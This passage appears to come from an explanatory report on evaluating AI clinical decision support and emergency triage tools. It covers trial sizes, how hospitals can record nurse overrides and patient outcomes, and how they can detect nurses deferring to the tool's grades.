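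Trials in live services are more realistic, but effects on patients' health are hard to detect in them. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a 2026 trial of AI Consult at 16 clinics in Kenya. The software reviews clinicians' work in the electronic record. Its developers wanted it to step in at key decision points without causing alert fatigue, according to an earlier study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). ReachMD reports that treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it, a difference that was not significant. Documentation and treatment planning improved.

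According to Epocrates, detecting a modest benefit in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients. By a standard calculation, a simple trial would need about 146,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.8%.

Triage grades are easier to study than deaths or treatment failures. A hospital could hide the tool's suggestion for a random half of patients and compare the share of critically ill patients in each half who get level 1 or 2. Detecting an improvement from 78.8% to 83.1%, the change seen after TriageGO was introduced, would take about 2,600 critically ill patients. If 4% of patients were critically ill, the study would need 65,000 visits, or about eight months at a department with 100,000 visits a year.

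### Counting overrides and their outcomes

Once a tool is in use, the hospital should record for each patient the nurse's first grade, the tool's grade, the final grade and what happened to the patient. An override rate uses only the tool's grade and the final grade. With all four records, the hospital can count how many of the tool's misses the nurses caught and how many of its correct alerts they dismissed, which are the two parts of the joint miss rate that depend on the nurses. It should count upward and downward overrides separately, because they carry different risks.

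The grade a nurse enters before seeing the tool's is especially valuable. If a nurse enters 2, sees the tool's less urgent 3, changes the grade to 3 and the patient then needs intensive care, the record shows that the advice probably led the nurse to abandon a correct judgment. Without the first grade, it looks as if nobody could have spotted the case. Audits of whether staff followed the software, like those of NHS 111 calls, would count it as a success.

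Such counts build up slowly. In the invented department, the tool misses 30 critically ill patients. If nurses caught 24 of them, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% interval from about 61% to 92%, which rules out a rate of 30%. But if the 30 misses were spread over a year, a monthly report would cover only two or three of them, too few for a useful estimate.

### How many low-graded patients to follow

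Records of this kind can miss a critically ill patient who gets a low grade from both the tool and the nurse, because the patient may go home and deteriorate elsewhere. To find such patients, the hospital has to follow up people who got low grades, for example by linking its records to death registers and other hospitals' admissions.

Suppose the invented department grades 20,000 patients a year below the top two levels. If nurses judge independently, the nurse and the tool both miss 6 critically ill patients in this group (0.03%). If nurses defer to the tool, both miss 21 (0.105%). To find out which is happening, the department must follow enough patients to tell these two rates apart.

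The chance of finding at least one missed patient among n people is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

where r is the share of low-graded patients who were critically ill. With r at 0.105%, the department must follow about 2,850 people to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. (A quick approximation is 3 divided by r.) But one case would not settle the question, because even if nurses judged independently, there would be a 57% chance of finding at least one among 2,850.

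To tell whether nurses are judging independently or deferring to the tool, the department needs a larger group of patients and a threshold for investigating. Among 8,000 low-graded patients, it would expect between two and three misses if nurses judge independently and between eight and nine if they defer. If it investigates whenever it finds six or more, it has an 84% chance of detecting deference and about a 4% chance of a false alarm. At 20,000 low-graded patients a year, reaching 8,000 would take about five months.

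The real number would be higher. Some patients would be impossible to trace, and some would become ill only after they left, so a clinician would have to review each apparent miss. The calculation also treats all patients alike. If the tool failed mainly for a group that made up a tenth of low-graded patients, following 8,000 members of that group would take four years. To find such an error sooner, a single hospital would need help from other hospitals that pool their records or from the tool's maker, which can compare results across all its customers.
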